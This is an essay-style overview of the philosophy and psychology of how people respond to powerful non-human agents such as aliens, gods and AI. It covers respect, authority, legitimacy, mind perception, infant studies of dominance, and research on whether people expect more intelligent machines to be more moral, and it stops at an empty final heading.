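# How people judge powerful aliens, machines and software as moral and political authorities

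## How respect, authority and moral standing differ

A powerful non-human agent is a being or system that acts towards goals and can affect people more than they can affect it. Gods are the oldest example, extraterrestrials appear in fiction, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now a practical case. Psychologists study whether people obey, trust, fear, admire or pity such agents, and philosophers ask which of those responses the agents would deserve. Both need to distinguish terms that people tend to confuse in everyday speech, especially "respect" and "authority".

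Suppose an alien lands beside a town. It is stronger than any army and cleverer than any person, and it tells the townspeople to leave by nightfall. Some of them fear it because it could kill them if they stayed. Others admire it for crossing interstellar space. A few feel they ought to leave simply because it told them to. A child who sees it limping feels sorry for it.

A person could fear, admire, pity and feel obliged to obey the same being all at once, but each feeling concerns something different about it. Fear concerns what the being can do to people, and admiration concerns how good it is, or how good it is at something. Feeling obliged to obey is appropriate only if the being has some right to give instructions, and pity only if things can go well or badly for the being itself. Knowing one of these things about a being doesn't settle the others. For example, it could be able to destroy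 a town, yet feel nothing and have no more right to order an evacuation than any other visitor.

### Two kinds of respect

The philosopher Stephen Darwall's "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) starts with two common beliefs that seem to contradict each other, that every person has a claim to respect and that only some people deserve it. As Lingle recounts in *Rethinking Respect*, Darwall resolved this by arguing that the word covers two attitudes. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact about a thing its due weight when deciding how to act. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone, and it comes in degrees. A townsperson who plans her evening around the visitor's weapons has recognition respect for them, though she may despise the visitor. Her neighbour may think highly of the visitor's courage and stay at home anyway.

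People can have recognition respect for laws, dangerous things, other people's feelings and persons as such, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003). Joel Feinberg drew finer distinctions in 1975. He used the German word *respekt* for the watchful, slightly fearful attitude that a new sailor ought to have towards the sea. *Observantia*, the moral counterpart, means regarding the other party as having a rightful claim on one's conduct, whatever the consequences for one's own safety. *Reverentia* is involuntary awe before something extraordinary, which both humbles and uplifts. An alien landing might well produce *respekt* and *reverentia* in everyone present without producing *observantia* in anyone.

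Philosophers disagree about Darwall's scheme. On a strict reading, appraisal respect concerns only moral character and traits that bear on it, though Lingle's examples include respecting someone as a philosopher. Her main objection is that a good opinion of someone is a ground for respect but is not respect itself. A person can see that a fashion designer excels and still not respect her as a designer. Lingle proposes that respecting someone means being inclined to take up their perspective because one values it. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, would replace Darwall's two kinds of respect with hierarchical and egalitarian respect, and argues that the hierarchical kind is fundamental. The dispute affects how to interpret surveys, because respondents who agree that they would "respect" a superior alien may mean that they would keep out of its way, think highly of it, or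 defer to it.

### Moral standing and moral agency

The child who pities the limping visitor thinks it has moral standing (also called moral status), which means that others owe it consideration for its own sake. Someone who scratches a parked car, by contrast, wrongs the owner, not the car. Ali Ladak, a researcher who has written on moral standing for AI, starts from the view that sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences, is enough for moral standing. It is harder to say whether sentience is also necessary. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, distinguishes concern for a being's welfare from respect for its authority to direct its own life, and asks whether some possible beings could be owed that respect even if they have no welfare to protect.

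Moral agency is the ability to do right or wrong and to bear responsibility for it. A baby has moral standing but no moral agency. An alien that understood ethics perfectly but felt nothing would be a moral agent, but people could dispute its moral standing.

### Authority, power and legitimacy

Suppose the visitor has inspected a dam upstream and expects it to burst. If the visitor knows enough about dams, the townspeople have a reason to believe what it says. This is epistemic authority, which philosophers also call theoretical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis. The townspeople would then leave because of the flood danger, as they would if they had read it off a gauge.

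Practical authority is a right to direct others that gives them a duty to comply. When a legislature with such authority sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers acquire a duty they did not have before. Most theorists hold that such a directive gives a content-independent reason to comply, meaning a reason that depends on who issued it and in what form, regardless of what it requires. Robert Paul Wolff described obedience as doing what someone says "because he tells you to do it". Authority can also be limited in scope, as when a manager may assign tasks at work but not dangerous or immoral ones.

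Some philosophers use "authority" for something weaker, a justification for issuing and enforcing orders that doesn't give anyone a duty to obey them. If the dam in the valley really is failing, the visitor might be justified in carrying people out by force even though they had no duty to leave when it told them to. Philosophers disagree about what would create that duty. One candidate is consent. Another is Joseph Raz's test, which is met when people would act better on their own reasons by following the directives than by judging for themselves.

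A person can have power without any right to it. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance, on whatever basis. He distinguished this from the probability that a particular group will obey a particular command. In his example, a large bank that can dictate terms to smaller ones has power over them but does not yet command them. Weber also saw that obedience is poor evidence of what people believe, since they may comply out of habit, for gain, or from helplessness when they have no acceptable alternative. He thought that none of these motives makes a system of rule reliable unless people also believe the rule is legitimate.

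That belief can rest on legal rules, on tradition, or on what Weber called charisma, which is directly relevant to superior beings. Followers treat a charismatic leader as having supernatural, superhuman or at least exceptional powers. They recognize the leader because of a sign, originally a miracle, and tend to withdraw that recognition if the leader stops bringing them benefits. Weber's example is the Chinese monarch, who could have to do public penance and even abdicate because of a drought or a flood.

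Weber was describing beliefs. Political philosophers more often use "legitimacy" to mean that power is rightful, which its subjects can be wrong about, and call the subjects' belief "perceived legitimacy". The line between the two is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes David Beetham's view that power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, and that merely believing it legitimate is not enough. An experiment can measure whether participants think an alien's rule is rightful, but whether they are correct has to be settled by argument.

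### How people perceive minds

People can't directly observe whether an alien or a robot feels anything, so their views about its moral standing and responsibility depend partly on the mind they think it has. Psychologists call this judgment mind perception. Much of the later research builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a web survey about 13 characters: seven living humans, from a seven-week-old fetus to adults, including the respondent; a frog, a dog and a chimpanzee; a dead woman; God; and a sociable robot named Kismet.

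Each survey asked one question about the 13 characters, shown two at a time. For each of the 78 pairs, respondents compared the two characters on a five-point scale. Eighteen surveys asked which character had more of a mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. Six others asked for personal judgments, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

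The researchers then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups, which they called Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high on Agency and low on Experience. They thought the five-month-old baby had a lot of Experience but little Agency. They rated ordinary adults highest on both and the dead woman as having neither, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). They placed Kismet between the chimpanzee and a five-year-old girl on Agency, and about level with the dead woman on Experience.

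The two dimensions correlated with different moral judgments. Respondents' views on whether a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with its perceived Agency (0.82) than with its perceived Experience (0.22). Their reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with Experience (0.85) than with Agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived Agency is linked to moral agency and perceived Experience to moral standing. Gray and Wegner later proposed a stronger opposition, moral typecasting, in which people see someone either as a moral agent or as a being whom others can wrong. Moral standing may not depend on Experience alone, however. *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012) argues that people use both dimensions as independent cues when they judge it.

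The survey is well known, but its limits are easy to overlook. Its correlations with moral judgments rest on 13 data points, one for each character. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and Agency for 8%, and some capacities were tied almost equally to both dimensions. Consciousness, for example, had a loading (a measure of how closely a capacity follows a dimension) of 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency. Other psychologists have since proposed models with one, three and five dimensions. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) reported in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* that the respondents were volunteers who found the site through links and that 70% were Christian. More religious respondents rated God higher on Agency and the girl, the dog and the chimpanzee lower. None of the six personal judgments was about which character people should obey, so the study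 provides evidence about moral standing and responsibility but not about authority.

More recent research also finds that people attribute little feeling to machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 26 entities on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But they held a Tesla self-driving car about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, even though they thought the car was far less able to plan and control itself.

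### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the evidence about aliens and much of that about AI comes from vignette studies, in which people read a short invented case and judge it. In two of the studies in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett had participants rate an AI, read about a breakthrough that raised either its intelligence or its morality, and rate it again. Because the researchers changed one described trait at a time, they could trace a shift in the ratings to that trait. Vignettes are weaker evidence of how people would act, because participants risk nothing by answering. Someone who says she would refuse an alien's order has never had to refuse one. Readers may also disbelieve what the story stipulates without saying so.

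Opinion polls show how common a view is in a whole population and, if repeated, whether it is spreading. They seldom show why people hold it, and their wording can change the result. In one nationally representative American survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 10% of respondents believed that ChatGPT was sentient. The pollsters had defined sentience for them as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, and the figure could have been different without that definition.

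Laboratory experiments record what people do, so they don't rely on people's forecasts of their own behaviour. An experimenter can have a robot ask a participant to keep doing a tedious task and measure how long the participant continues. But Weber's problem remains, because the same compliance can come from trust, habit, unease or a belief that the robot is entitled to ask. Some participants will really be obeying the scientist who put the robot there. Ethical rules also keep the stakes far below anything a superior alien could threaten.

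Brain measurements detect reactions that people might not report. Electrodes on the scalp can register a response within a fraction of a second, and scanners can show roughly where activity rises. If people showed similar brain activity when watching someone strike a robot and when watching someone strike a person, that would suggest some shared processing, but it would not establish that they grant the robot moral standing. A single brain region takes part in many tasks, and people can wince when something is struck even if they believe it feels nothing.

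No result of these kinds can establish by itself that an agent has moral standing or a right to obedience. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Humans first* that psychology may still weaken the case for a moral view by showing that the view depends on factors philosophers regard as morally irrelevant.

### Why researchers invent aliens

Real animals make poor test cases for these questions because they differ from humans in too many ways at once. A person who rescues a human before a chimpanzee might be responding to intelligence, language, moral agency or species alone, the last of which philosophers call speciesism. Caviola and colleagues point out that comparing animals with severely impaired humans only partly helps, because those humans still belong to a species whose members typically have advanced minds. Researchers also cannot ask whom a chimpanzee ought to rescue,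 because chimpanzees do not reason about right and wrong.

An invented alien can have any combination of traits. It can be smarter than a human but physically helpless, very strong but dull, or a slow-witted member of a brilliant species. It can also make its own moral choices. People also have no habits to defend in how they treat aliens. Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* gives the example of the film character E.T., whose species nobody has eaten or put in a circus.

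Such cases are far-fetched, but Caviola and colleagues reply that psychologists have learned a good deal from runaway trolley dilemmas, which are also remote from daily life. A more specific problem is that readers fill in whatever the story omits, so someone who pictures E.T. is judging a different creature from someone who pictures an invading army. Some experimenters therefore give all their imaginary species the same eyes, limbs and diet, and vary only the trait they want to test.

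## Why power tends to earn respect

The townspeople would naturally fear an alien that could destroy their town, but it is harder to see why the same power should make some of them think well of it. Philosophers have observed for centuries that people esteem the powerful, and psychologists have found a similar tendency in two-year-olds. They have offered several explanations, some of which work only if the powerful party is much like a human.

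### Hobbes, Hume and Smith on esteem for the powerful

In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes treated honour as the acknowledgement of power. He described honouring someone as showing that one values them highly. Asking a person for help honours them because it is a sign that one thinks they have the power to help, and the harder the task, the greater the honour. Obeying a person also honours them, since nobody obeys someone who they think can neither help nor hurt them. Hobbes accepted that, on this view, a great and difficult act brings honour whether or not it is just. He remarked that the ancient poets meant to honour their gods when they described the gods' thefts and rapes.

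Honour in Hobbes's sense is close to recognition respect, and a person can honour the alien while despising it. Hobbes leaves out the warmer attitude of someone who thinks the alien is magnificent.

David Hume tried to explain why people esteem the powerful in *Of our esteem for the rich and powerful*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He classed esteem as a kind of love and wrote that nothing tends to produce it more than a person's power and riches. He considered three causes. People might enjoy the sight of a rich man's house and gardens, hope that he will share his wealth with them, or feel, through sympathy, the pleasure he takes in it. Mattey points out in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that all three could operate at once and that Hume was looking for the most influential. Hume chose sympathy. He argued that hope of gain could not be the main cause because people esteem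 the rich and powerful even when they expect nothing from them. Captors, for example, treat prisoners of war according to their rank.

In a passage reprinted in *The Essays of Adam Smith*, Adam Smith wrote that people defer to superiors more often out of admiration for their situation than in expectation of private benefit. But he thought this admiration was often misplaced, because people give wealth and greatness the admiration that only wisdom and virtue deserve. In *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments*, he wrote that the disposition to admire the rich and powerful is necessary to maintain ranks and social order, but is also "the great and most universal cause of the corruption of our moral sentiments". If Smith is right, people's admiration for a powerful alien is poor evidence that the alien has earned it.

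### Why the weaker side yields

Some of what Hobbes called honour requires no admiration at all, as a simple model of a contest shows. Suppose the alien wants the town's reservoir. Let *p* be the townspeople's chance of winning a fight over it, *V* the value of the reservoir to them, and *C* the cost to them of fighting and losing. Count giving up the reservoir without a fight as zero. If they fight, they gain *V* with probability *p* and lose *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average they can expect

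*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Fighting is better than yielding only if this is above zero, which means that *pV* must exceed (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *V* is 10 and *C* is 20. Then *pV* is 2 and (1 − *p*)*C* is 16, so the townspeople would lose 14 on average by fighting, and they should yield. They should fight only if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/(*V* + *C*), or two-thirds here. Even an evenly matched side would do better to back down at these stakes. With *p* at 0.2, the reservoir would have to be worth more than 80 to justify a fight. It might be if the town had no other water, which is why desperate people sometimes fight when they will probably lose.

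Both sides can avoid a damaging fight if they can judge *p* beforehand, and many animals seem to do this. *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access* cites observations that primates, lions, hyenas and insects are more likely to attack outsiders they outnumber.

The model is crude. It treats the contest as a single event, though a town that gives up its reservoir today may face a demand for its farmland tomorrow. It also explains why people yield to power but not why they respect it. A shopkeeper can correctly decide to empty the till for an armed robber without thinking any better of the robber.

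### Dominance and prestige

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001) that prestige and dominance have different origins. Dominance is rank that someone holds through the ability to threaten or harm, and humans share it with many other animals. Prestige is rank that others freely give to someone for skill or knowledge. Henrich and Gil-White traced it to how much humans learn from one another. A novice hunter does better by copying the best hunter in camp than by working everything out alone, but he has to get close enough to watch, so he offers praise, gifts and help in exchange for access. A newcomer who can't yet tell who hunts well can look for whoever already has a following. As a result, people who already receive deference attract more of it, and they may keep their prestige after their skill has gone.

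The theory predicts that people will keep away from dominant superiors and avoid staring at them, but will seek out prestigious superiors and watch them closely.

Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues tested whether both kinds of rank bring influence in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013). They put nearly 200 students into small groups of strangers and asked them to rank pieces of equipment by how useful they would be for surviving a crash on the Moon. Each student ranked the items privately before the group agreed on a list, so the researchers could see whose opinions had shaped the result. Afterwards the students rated one another. Those seen as intimidating had more influence, and so did those respected for their ability. Students liked the prestigious members of their group but did not particularly like the dominant ones. In a second study, people who watched video clips of the groups looked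 longer at both dominant and prestigious members than at the rest.

So an overbearing person can get their way in a group without anyone admiring them. But the experiment was short, and the participants were students solving a puzzle, who could do each other little harm. It doesn't show how people would treat someone who could really hurt them.

### What infants expect of powerful agents

If people had to learn from their culture that the strong get their way, very young infants should not expect it. Researchers test what infants expect by timing how long they look at a scene, assuming that they look longer at unexpected outcomes.

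Thomsen, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2011), in *Big and Mighty*, used this method in five experiments with 144 infants. The infants watched cartoons of a large block and a small block, each with an eye and a mouth. The blocks first crossed a platform one at a time, in opposite directions. Then they met in the middle and bumped into each other three times, until one bowed down and moved aside. In the first experiment, 16 infants aged 11 to 16 months looked for an average of 20.0 seconds when the large block gave way and 12.0 seconds when the small one did.

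A second experiment with 64 infants suggested that this expectation develops late in the first year. Eight-month-olds did not look longer when the large block yielded, but infants of 12 to 13 months clearly did (29.0 seconds against 18.0). Ten-month-olds also looked longer (21.7 seconds against 14.4), but this result is less secure because it was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in just the predicted direction.

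The other three experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Infants looked about equally long at the large and small blocks when each bowed alone, so they weren't just more interested in seeing a big object fall over. The difference also disappeared when one block bowed behind the other's back, and when the blocks had no faces and passed without any conflict. The infants' reaction seems to have depended on two agents having conflicting goals.

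Infants also use cues other than body size to predict who will win a conflict. *Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies* (Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which infants of 6 to 12 months expected a member of a group of three to prevail over a member of a group of two. By 12 months, infants expected a character that had won one contest to beat the same opponent again.

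In *Preverbal infants expect agents exhibiting counterintuitive capacities to gain access*, Meng, Nakawake and colleagues (2021) tested a cue more relevant to gods and aliens. They made all their cartoon characters the same size and gave some impossible abilities. In one experiment, 24 infants aged 12 to 16 months saw one character walk down into a valley and up the other side to collect a reward, while another floated straight across. The two then competed for a new reward, and one backed off. The infants looked longer when the walker won (23.0 seconds) than when the floater won (15.7 seconds), which suggests that they expected the floater to win.

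The character that floated across the valley had also taken the shorter route, so infants might have expected it to win because it was more efficient. The researchers therefore showed another 24 infants the same movements with a bridge across the valley, and there was no longer a difference in looking time (15.9 seconds against 16.7). They found the same pattern with a character that disappeared in front of each obstacle and reappeared beyond it. Infants looked longer when its ordinary rival won (19.9 seconds against 14.5), but not when screens hid the character as it passed, which gave its disappearance a normal explanation.

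Meng and colleagues connect these results with the shamans and god-kings who have claimed authority based on supernatural powers, and suggest that linking such powers with authority is a fundamental feature of human nature. But 96 infants at one Japanese laboratory are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The infants' parents could also see the videos and might have unintentionally influenced them. Although the infants expected the floating character to get the reward, this doesn't show that they thought it had a right to the reward or to anyone's obedience.

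The experiment by Margoni and colleagues deals more directly with authority. They distinguish fear-based power, which rests on coercion, from respect-based power. The second kind includes both the legitimate power of an authority figure and the influence of a prestigious person, who may sway others but has no right to give them orders. The researchers reasoned that people who obey out of respect will keep obeying when the leader leaves, while people who obey out of fear may stop.

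Researchers showed 21-month-olds a cartoon of three characters playing with a ball. In one version, a leader in a large headdress arrived, and the three bowed and gave her the ball. In the other, a bully hit each of them on the head with a stick and took it. In both versions, the newcomer then told them it was time for bed, watched them file into a house, and left. Infants who had seen the leader looked longer when the three came back out than when they went to sleep, as if they had expected the characters to keep obeying. Infants who had seen the bully looked equally long at both outcomes. They did expect obedience if the bully stayed to watch, but infants expected disobedience if the person giving the order had little or no power.

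Each condition had only 16 infants, and the leader differed from the bully in several ways, including her headdress and her slight bow in return. The results don't show which of these cues the infants used, or whether they saw the leader as an authority or an admired friend. Still, the results suggest that children under two already treat obedience as having more than one possible basis.

### Whom toddlers prefer

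Expecting someone to win is different from liking them. In *Preferring the Mighty to the Meek*, Thomas, Abramyan and colleagues (2016) used two puppets to act out a similar conflict for children aged 21 to 31 months. The puppets met in the middle of a stage, and one bowed and moved aside. An experimenter who did not know which puppet had won then offered the child both and asked, "Which one do you like?" Of 22 children, 18 reached for the winner. In a second experiment, one puppet bowed and the other passed it, but there was no conflict between them. Of 21 children, 11 chose the puppet that got across, about as many as expected by chance.

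The team repeated the first result in *Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force* (2018), where 20 of 23 toddlers chose the winner. But when one puppet won by knocking the other down, 18 of 22 toddlers reached for the loser. "Human toddlers prefer winners, but they seem to avoid bullies," Ashley Thomas said in UC Irvine's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019). Bonobos, by contrast, apparently always prefer the winner (KUER, 2018).

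Younger infants showed the opposite preference. In *Infants Choose Those Who Defer in Conflicts*, Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka ran six experiments with infants aged 10 to 16 months, who tended to choose the puppet that yielded. In one experiment, 24 of 30 chose it, according to Neuroscience News' *Infants 10 to 16 months old prefer those who yield in conflicts*. The researchers suggest that humans begin life avoiding high-ranking individuals, as many animals do to escape aggression. Some time between 16 and 21 months, infants start to approach high-ranking people, perhaps because they can offer protection, guidance and knowledge.

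Thomas and colleagues also raise the possibility that toddlers generalize from their parents, who usually get their way and usually look after them. They mention that the puppets were only 12.5 centimetres tall, which is an important limitation for this topic. A toddler who happily picks up a tiny winner might hide from one her own size, and even more so from one much larger.

Some evidence suggests that toddlers are wary of dominance itself. In *Toddlers' sensitivity to dominance traits from faces* (2023), toddlers looked longer at non-dominant faces than at dominant ones in two experiments, one with artificial faces and one with women's faces. They may have found the dominant faces threatening, though looking longer at a face does not always mean liking it.

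A larger worry is whether the toddler results would replicate. The experiments used a choice test from research on whether infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it back down. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), repeated the hill experiment with 567 infants in 37 laboratories, and 49% chose the helper. Each result in the toddler studies rests on about 20 children. The first study also excluded 21 of the 64 children recruited, mostly because they refused to choose or took both puppets.

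The failure doesn't directly count against the finding about winners, since the infants in the hill experiment were at most ten and a half months old and saw a different kind of interaction. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) later did find a preference for helpers, using a different scene and measuring where infants looked instead of what they grabbed. But McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, note that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that researchers can rarely tell which. The puppet experiments are not yet strong enough evidence for a theory of human nature. The expectation that large agents win is better supported than the toddlers' preferences, because it has been tested in several control experiments and a similar result was found for group size.

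### Dependence and perceived legitimacy

Power can also affect whether people think it is rightful. One way it might do so is through outcome dependence, which means relying on another party for something one needs. Van der Toorn's *The Legitimation of Inequality* summarizes five studies that she published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011. Three were field studies in educational, political and legal settings. People who depended more on an authority had more trust and confidence in it and were more willing to defer to it.

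Those correlations could also arise because people choose to depend on authorities they already trust. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which they made some participants more dependent than others. These participants saw the authority as more legitimate and went along more readily with extra requests. They also thought they had received better outcomes, although the outcomes were identical. Fair procedures and good results also raised perceived legitimacy, but dependence had a separate effect.

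The researchers explain this with system-justification theory, which holds that people want to believe the social arrangements they live under are fair. People dislike thinking that someone controls their livelihood without any right to, and those who can't leave may find it easier to decide that the authority is legitimate. In a 2015 follow-up with other colleagues, van der Toorn found that American employees who depended more on their jobs financially saw their supervisors as more legitimate. Priming participants to feel powerless also made them more inclined to justify inequalities of race, class and gender, though priming has a poor record of replication in social psychology.

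Some studies have not found this effect. Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine that their government was distributing aid after a flood. Students thought the government more legitimate if it shared the aid fairly, listened to the people affected and gave the student something. But they thought it less legitimate when the story made them dependent on it. Mazepus and van Leeuwen also cite Mark Brandt's 2013 analysis of large surveys from the United States and other countries, which found that income, education and other markers of social position either had no substantial relation to trust in authorities or did not relate to it as the theory predicts.

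These studies measured different things. A poor person doesn't necessarily depend on a particular official. A student reading about an imaginary flood has no need to reassure himself about the officials handling it, whereas some of the 2011 research concerned a real water shortage in California. Dependence may raise perceived legitimacy only when it is real and hard to escape, but this is a guess. The evidence that fair treatment raises legitimacy is more consistent.

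### How groups resist dominators

People in many small societies without police or armies resist anyone who tries to rule them, which suggests that power alone does not earn esteem. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm documented this resistance in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) and *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), using ethnographers' reports on dozens of small-scale societies. When someone tried to order the others about, they usually stopped him. They criticized or mocked him, ignored his instructions, or moved camp without him. They might remove a leader from a formal position, and in extreme cases they killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group as a whole dominates anyone who would otherwise dominate its members.

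The contest model explains why this can work. One man with a 0.2 chance of beating a bully should give in. If his neighbours join him and raise the chance to 0.8 with the same stakes, *pV* is 8 and (1 − *p*)*C* is 4, so standing up to the bully becomes the better choice. It helps that everyone in camp benefits from being rid of the bully, though each may still hope somebody else will take the risk.

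Some groups are suspicious even of prestige. Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung of the Kalahari in the 1960s, described how they belittled a hunter's kill as skinny or worthless, so that success would not make him arrogant. They still valued good hunters, but would not accept one who began to think of himself as a chief.

Boehm's evidence comes from reports that many observers wrote for their own purposes, and modern foragers are an imperfect guide to how earlier humans lived. Many people in large states also put up with rulers they could, in principle, overthrow together. But his cases are hard to reconcile with any view that power reliably earns respect. They fit better with the toddlers' choices. People may like those who succeed and still object to being pushed around.

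### Which routes could apply to a non-human agent

The contest calculation applies to anything that can hurt people, whatever it is made of and whether or not it has feelings, but *p* can be hard to estimate. People judge an opponent by its size, numbers and past victories. These may be poor guides to the strength of an alien, which could be small and alone and still win, and software has no body to size up. People could badly misjudge such opponents, and yield or fight when they shouldn't.

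Abilities that look impossible might also earn respect. An alien that floated across a valley would give adults the same cue that Meng and colleagues gave infants, although their experiments did not test adults or machines. Many religions attribute such abilities to their gods, whom believers may also value as a source of order.

Prestige could extend to an alien engineer or a chess program, since people can admire a skill without caring who has it. But part of the original reason for deference would be missing, because a novice hunter has to please an expert to learn from him, while anyone can play against a chess program. The program's skill at chess also gives people no reason to take its advice on other subjects, unless they assume that an agent so intelligent must also be wise or good.

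Hume's explanation is the least likely to apply to machines. It requires admirers to share the pleasure that the powerful take in their position, and people attribute little feeling to machines. They might share the pleasure of an alien emperor who visibly enjoyed his position.

People can depend on something that has no mind. A town that gets its water from an alien's dam depends on the alien, and a hospital that can't run without certain software depends on the software, or on the company that can turn it off. If the 2011 findings generalize, these people might come to see the arrangement as rightful because they can't do without it. But the studies all concerned human authorities, and the flood experiment suggests that dependence can just as easily cause resentment.

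Resistance would also work differently. Mockery stops a hunter from giving orders because he cares what the others think of him, and moving camp without him hurts him because he needs them. An alien with its own food, ship and weapons might be unaffected by either. Customers could still put pressure on a company whose software started ordering them about, because it would lose money when they cancelled.

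## Why people expect intelligent agents to be good

The townspeople can safely assume that their visitor is very intelligent, because it crossed interstellar space. Some of them might also suppose that a being so advanced must have outgrown cruelty. Their safety depends more on this second assumption, since intelligence would make a hostile visitor more dangerous. Myers and Everett tested whether people assume something similar about machines.

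Their work builds on research into first impressions. People judge a stranger by whether he means them harm and whether he could carry it out. Psychologists call these two dimensions warmth (or morality) and competence, which includes intelligence. A person can be brilliant but selfish, yet people's judgment of one dimension often affects their judgment of the other. This may partly be a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect improves people's opinion of them in others. Stellar and Willer found in 2018 that people thought those who had acted immorally were less competent, even though they said moral character should be irrelevant to job performance.

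### Tom and OmegaAI

Myers and Everett ran nine studies, including four pilots, with about 3,900 people in Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. However, their supplement is inconsistent about whether they did so for one study.

In that study, 695 participants each read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. They learned that experts had tested Tom or OmegaAI on one trait, either intelligence or morality, and had found it extremely high or very low. Intelligence meant being able to reason, learn, understand the world and solve problems. Morality meant making good decisions, caring about the welfare of people and other conscious creatures, and not harming them. Participants then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous Tom or OmegaAI seemed. Each rating was a single question answered from 1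 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

Participants who read that OmegaAI was highly intelligent rated its morality 3.49 on average, while those who read that its intelligence was very low rated its morality 2.55. For Tom, the averages were 4.85 and 4.25. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 0.76 for the machine and 0.64 for the man. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People also inferred intelligence from morality. They thought a highly moral OmegaAI was more intelligent than an immoral one (5.30 against 4.69), and the gap for Tom was more than twice as large (5.24 against 3.81).

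In the next study, 739 participants rated Tom or OmegaAI twice, before and after a sudden improvement. In one version, Tom took a pill that raised his intelligence from very low to superhuman. OmegaAI improved through a breakthrough in machine learning. Its morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54 (*d* = 0.78), but Tom's rose only from 3.99 to 4.22 (*d* = 0.17).

Participants rated Tom, the human, near the middle of the morality scale even when he was very unintelligent, but they rated an unintelligent machine much lower. Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as natural in humans but think a machine would have to work it out.

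People did not conclude that a highly intelligent machine would be especially good. In both studies, participants rated OmegaAI below the midpoint for morality even after its intelligence rose, and they still thought it less moral than an average person. People in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence.

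### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A con artist may understand exactly why his victims would object to what he is doing. He knows moral norms and can apply them, which Myers and Everett call moral competence. But he lacks moral motivation, which is caring about those norms and the people they protect. A participant who calls a clever machine "moral" could mean that it has moral competence or that it has moral motivation.

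To separate the two, Myers and Everett ran two more studies, with 353 and 362 participants. They also narrowed the meaning of intelligence to how effectively Tom or OmegaAI could achieve its goals, whatever those were, so a program that was very good at tax fraud would count as highly intelligent.

Three questions measured moral competence: how much the agent knew about moral norms, how well it could predict the good and bad results of its actions, and how well it could explain why an action was right or wrong. Three others measured moral motivation: how much the agent cared about avoiding harm, how much it wanted to help others, and how fair it was.

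Participants expected the more intelligent machine to have more moral competence and more moral motivation. In the first of these studies, OmegaAI's average rating for moral competence was 2.08 when its intelligence was low and 4.01 when it was high. Its ratings for moral motivation were 2.77 and 4.03. In the second, its competence rating rose from 2.22 to 4.73 after a breakthrough, and its motivation rating rose from 2.76 to 4.51. Tom's motivation rating rose less, from 3.94 to 4.78. It makes sense to expect a more capable machine to understand moral norms better, but participants also expected a machine that had become better at achieving its goals to care more about others.

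People said the same when asked directly. In a final study, 365 people used sliders running from −50 to 50 to show how the jump in intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. On average, they expected OmegaAI's moral competence to rise by 19 points and its moral motivation by 14, and Tom's to rise by 19 and 12.

The fairness question may have inflated the motivation scores, because it also covered being unbiased and impartial. Someone could think a machine is impartial because it has no friends or relatives to favour, without thinking it cares about anyone. Myers and Everett averaged the answers to the three motivation questions, so their reported scores don't show how much participants changed their views of the machine's desire to help.

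People can also credit a machine with moral agency without thinking it good, since a villain is a moral agent too. Ladak and colleagues, like Gray and colleagues before them, found that perceived agency was associated with perceived moral agency, which is not the same as perceived goodness.

### More trust, but not less fear

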